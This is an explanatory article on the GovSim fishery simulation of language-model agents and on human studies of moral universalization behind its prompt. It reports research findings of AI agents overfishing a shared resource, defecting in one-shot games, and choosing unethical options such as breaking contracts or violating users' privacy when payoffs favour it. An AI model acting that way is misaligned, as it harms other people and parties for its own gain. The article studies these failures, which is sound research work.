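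Total gain was 207 when the agents predicted each other's behavior and 400 when they worked out a division (apparently for the whole group, since one agent can collect at most 120). Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction works poorly when all the agents run on the same model, because each agent predicts that the others will reason as it does and they all adjust in the same way. The comparison shows that the results of a no-discussion experiment can depend heavily on how the agents are prompted to think, but it doesn't measure what discussion would have added, because neither group could talk.

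Agreements in the original GovSim are only promises. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of the fishery in which agents discuss possible rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine agents for catching too much, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group.

Some versions of this fishery can't support all five agents through fishing alone. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove a member and save the rest, but almost never passed them.

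## The research on people and what GovSim took from it

The universalization prompt takes its name and rationale from research on how people judge right and wrong. Many people think it is wrong to skip an election, although one missing vote almost never changes the result. Picking a few flowers in a public park is similar. One person who does it harms nobody, but if everybody did it, the park would have no flowers. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Laura Schulz, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman set out to explain why people condemn acts like these.

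Their answer is that people sometimes judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody felt free to do it. By this test, dentistry is acceptable even though society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, because most people are free to become dentists but don't want to.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on what they call threshold problems, where an act does no harm until a certain number of people do it. If only one person does it, that person benefits and nobody else is worse off, so a theory based only on actual harm has trouble explaining why the act seems wrong. Robbery is different because each robbery does harm by itself, so people can see that it is wrong without imagining everyone doing it.

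### The model

The model compares two imagined worlds. Let *U*(*n*) be the total welfare of the group when *n* people do the act. In the first world everyone feels bound not to do it, so *n* = 0. In the second everyone feels free to, and the act is done by all those who want to do it. Levine and colleagues call these people the interested parties and write their number as *n*ᵢ. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

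*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*ᵢ)] + β)).

This probability is lower the more welfare falls from the first world to the second. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are about equally good.

Suppose a fishery can support up to seven people using a powerful new hook. If three fishermen want the hook, all three could use it without harm, so the model predicts that people will tend to accept it. If ten want it, the fish population would collapse once they all felt free to use it, so the model predicts that people will tend to judge it wrong for any one of them to use it, even if the other nine have no intention of doing so. As an illustration, let τ be 1 and β be −1. When the two worlds are equally good, the probability of "acceptable" is 73%. When freedom to use the hook would lower welfare by two units,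 it is 27%.

Other accounts of moral judgment make different predictions:

- An outcome-based judge asks what one more hook would actually do. If nobody else is going to use one, the answer is the same whether three people want it or ten.
- A pessimistic outcome-based judge assumes that everyone who wants the hook will end up using it. One more hook then matters only near the threshold, because far beyond it the fish are doomed anyway.
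- A rule-based judge asks whether a rule forbids the hook.
- A norm-based judge asks how many other people disapprove of it.

### Experiments with adults

In the main experiment, 608 people read about a lakeside town where 20 vacationers fish. The fish population is safe if fewer than three people use a new hook, and certain to collapse if more than seven do. John, one of the vacationers, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version of the story, the other 19 aren't interested because they have enough fish. In the other, all 19 would like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the lake.

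John's hook does no damage in either version, and the town has no rule against it. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was. Neither the outcome-based accounts nor the rule-based one predicts this difference. Levine and colleagues found similar results with stories about gathering mushrooms or clams, hunting birds and trapping rabbits.

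This test did not rule out the norm-based account, because participants might infer that the town disapproves of the hook if 19 people want it but refuse to use it. A second experiment, with 250 people, therefore kept the vacationers' attitudes the same and varied whether the fish population could withstand widespread use of the hook. All the vacationers were interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and they knew of no danger to the fish. John's use of the hook was acceptable to 51% of participants who read that more than five hooks would destroy the fish population, and to 93% of those who read that no such limit existed.

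People also recognized the reasoning when they read it. In a separate study, participants marked "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing explanation in 77% of their responses to threshold problems. They chose it less often for acts such as hitting someone, where they preferred the explanation that the act harmed a person.

But many participants did not universalize. In another experiment, Levine and colleagues asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people, from none to 19. They found that 55% accepted John's hook every time and 18% rejected it every time. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people passed the threshold, as the model predicts. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to this group alone. They also excluded people who failed control questions, 394 of 1,000 in the main experiment and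 half of the 700 in this one. The percentages therefore describe only people who understood and accepted the unusual premise that John can be sure nobody will follow him.

### Whose welfare counts

Levine and colleagues also tested whether John's use of the hook seems wrong because he would ruin his own fishing if everyone did the same. They gave some participants a story in which John runs a tour boat instead. A new motor oil would raise his profits and those of the fishermen. If too many people used it, the fish would die, but John's business would be fine. Even so, 71% of participants found his use of the oil acceptable when the fishermen weren't interested in it, compared with 42% when they were.

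The mechanism differs from one common reading of Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether an act would defeat its own purpose if everyone did it. John's oil passes that test, because his boat would still make more money after the fish were gone. Many participants condemned it anyway, apparently because they counted the welfare of everyone who used the lake.

### Children

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that moral reasoning of this kind appears only in adults, and usually only after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues looked for it in 191 children aged 4 to 11, recruited in a Boston park. In one of their stories, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path made of rocks. In one version he is the only child who wants a rock, and in the other all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact.

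Children were more likely to say that Jimmy's act was okay when nobody else wanted a rock (p = 0.009), and the researchers found no sign that the effect changed with age. But the effect was small. Of the 180 children who answered both kinds of story, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 changed their answer in the direction the model predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. The researchers urge caution because they ran fewer checks with the children than with the adults and didn't test all of the model's predictions.

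### Cutting in line

The stories in these experiments described what would happen if many people used the hook, so participants didn't have to work it out. *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, a 2023 paper by Kwon, Tan and colleagues, tested whether people can imagine the consequences for themselves. Levine and Tenenbaum were co-authors, but Kleiman-Weiner was not.

The researchers also extended the account from new situations to cases where someone breaks a familiar rule. They made videos of a game in which eight characters line up to collect water and one leaves the line to get it faster. Forty-nine people watched this on 39 maps and rated how acceptable it was. On some maps, the whole group could leave the line without trouble because water was easy to reach from many sides. On others, they would all get stuck in a narrow passage if everyone left the line.

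For each map, Kwon and colleagues simulated what would happen if all eight characters headed straight for the water. They also measured how the one line-cutter affected the others' waiting times. The predictions that best matched people's ratings used both kinds of information and correlated with the ratings at 0.89. Without the simulation of everyone leaving the line, the correlation fell to 0.84. On one map, the line-cutter made the group faster overall and did very little harm, but people still judged the act wrong. If everyone had done it, the whole group would have been slower.

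When the researchers analyzed each person separately, universalization helped predict the ratings of 64% of them. Nobody had asked these people to think about everyone leaving the line or told them what would happen if everyone did.

### From the lakeside town to GovSim

Kleiman-Weiner was the second author of the 2020 paper and a joint first author of both versions of the GovSim study. Four of his GovSim co-authors, Jin, Sachan, Mihalcea and Schölkopf, had written *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), on language models and human moral judgment, with Levine and Tenenbaum from the 2020 team.

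In the GovSim preprint, Piatti and colleagues present the universalization prompt as an application of the 2020 paper, which they also name as an inspiration for their fishing scenario, along with work by Ostrom and the economist H. Scott Gordon. They write that "when making decisions", people adopt rules that would have better consequences if universalized. But Levine and colleagues asked participants only to judge whether John's act was acceptable, and the participants had no fish of their own to give up. Someone who thinks overfishing is wrong may still overfish, so the human experiments don't show that universalizing makes people cooperate.

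The GovSim agents chose their own harvests, and the researchers gave them more of the answer than participants in the 2020 study received. Those participants knew how many hooks the lake could support, but they had to connect that fact with the number of people who wanted a hook and then decide whether it mattered morally. The universalization prompt gives the agent that connection and the sustainable share. It doesn't include the question "what if everybody did that?" or a statement that overharvesting is wrong.

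The prompt also universalizes the act itself rather than the freedom to do it. Levine and colleagues rejected universalizing the act because it would imply that becoming a dentist is wrong, since society couldn't function if everyone became one. The distinction makes little difference in the fishery, where all five agents are fishermen who want fish.

A more important difference is that one person's excess can do harm in GovSim. If four agents each take 10 tons from a full lake and the fifth takes 11, the remaining 49 tons double to only 98 instead of 100. An agent could see a reason not to take the extra ton by considering this actual outcome, without imagining that everyone else does the same. Levine and colleagues designed their stories so that John's act was harmless, which let them distinguish universalization from ordinary concern about consequences, but we can't tell from GovSim harvests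 which of the two led an agent to hold back.

### Moral reasoning or planning information

Piatti and colleagues call this moral reasoning because, they argue, the prompt makes the consequences of collective action more salient, as universalization does in people. The human research gives this some support. In the second hook experiment, only a fact about the lake differed between the two groups, and it cut the share of people who accepted John's hook from 93% to 51%. Information about a threshold can evidently change a moral judgment without any moral language. The prompt could have worked on the agents in the same way.

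But the same information is also useful to an agent with no moral concerns. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to conserve the resource if it plans for the long run. If the other four fishermen each take 10 tons a month, the fifth could take the remaining 60 tons in the first month and empty the lake, or he could take 10 tons a month and have 120 by the end of the year. Once he knows the limit, he has reason to choose the smaller catch whether he is greedy or cares about the village.

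The evidence favors the planning explanation, because in later tests most of the prompt's benefit came from the number. Piatti and colleagues measured only how much the agents took, not whether the agents thought taking more was wrong. In EuroSafeAI's *Research Line*, a list of publications, Jin's research group nevertheless describes the more successful agents as "leveraging moral reasoning".

The tour-boat story suggests a better test, in which some agents earn a living that doesn't depend on the fish but make choices that still affect the fishermen. If the universalization prompt made those agents hold back, they couldn't be doing it to protect their own income.

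### Failures of reasoning or of alignment

The collapses in the default condition look like failures of reasoning if the agents mainly lacked information. If the agents knew the consequences and didn't care, the problem is alignment, meaning whether a model's goals are the ones people want it to have. In the preprint's abstract, Piatti and colleagues leaned toward the first view, describing most models' inability to universalize as a weakness in their reasoning skills.

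Jin took a similar position in a June 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post said the GovSim failures appeared to be "a reasoning limitation rather than a fundamental alignment failure", because stronger models consistently did better. But it did not claim that better reasoning always leads to cooperation. In another game, agents could join an institution that punished members who contributed too little to a common fund. Most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stayed out. This was a poor choice even on selfish grounds, because they ended up with lower payoffs for themselves as well as for the group.

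According to the post, better reasoning can help as long as the interests of the individual and the group coincide, as they largely do in GovSim over a full year. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin, Mihalcea, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) examined games where those interests diverge. To earn the most in these games, an agent had to do something unethical, such as break a contract or violate users' privacy. The models did not consistently choose the ethical option, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. These games test moral motivation more directly than the fishery does, because a selfish agent that plans well has no reason to avoid the unethical option.

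Newer models show the same problem in games that last a single round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another study co-authored by Jin, found that they consistently defected, whether or not they had reasoning turned on. With no future rounds to protect, defecting is the correct choice for a selfish agent, so more reasoning would not change that choice unless the agent also cared about the other player. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supported the GovSim research, now takes a similar view of AI agents more generally. Its *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) describes failures such as free-riding and exploitation as "not merely a consequence of insufficient reasoning".

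Numbers can even make models less cooperative. In *The Multi-Agent Minefield* (2026), Jin, Pham and colleagues had 15 models each play two-player games against a copy of itself. The models reached the best combined outcome about 4% less often when the prompt gave the payoffs as explicit numbers instead of telling a story. Those numbers showed each player what it could gain by defecting, whereas the number in the GovSim prompt showed how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock.
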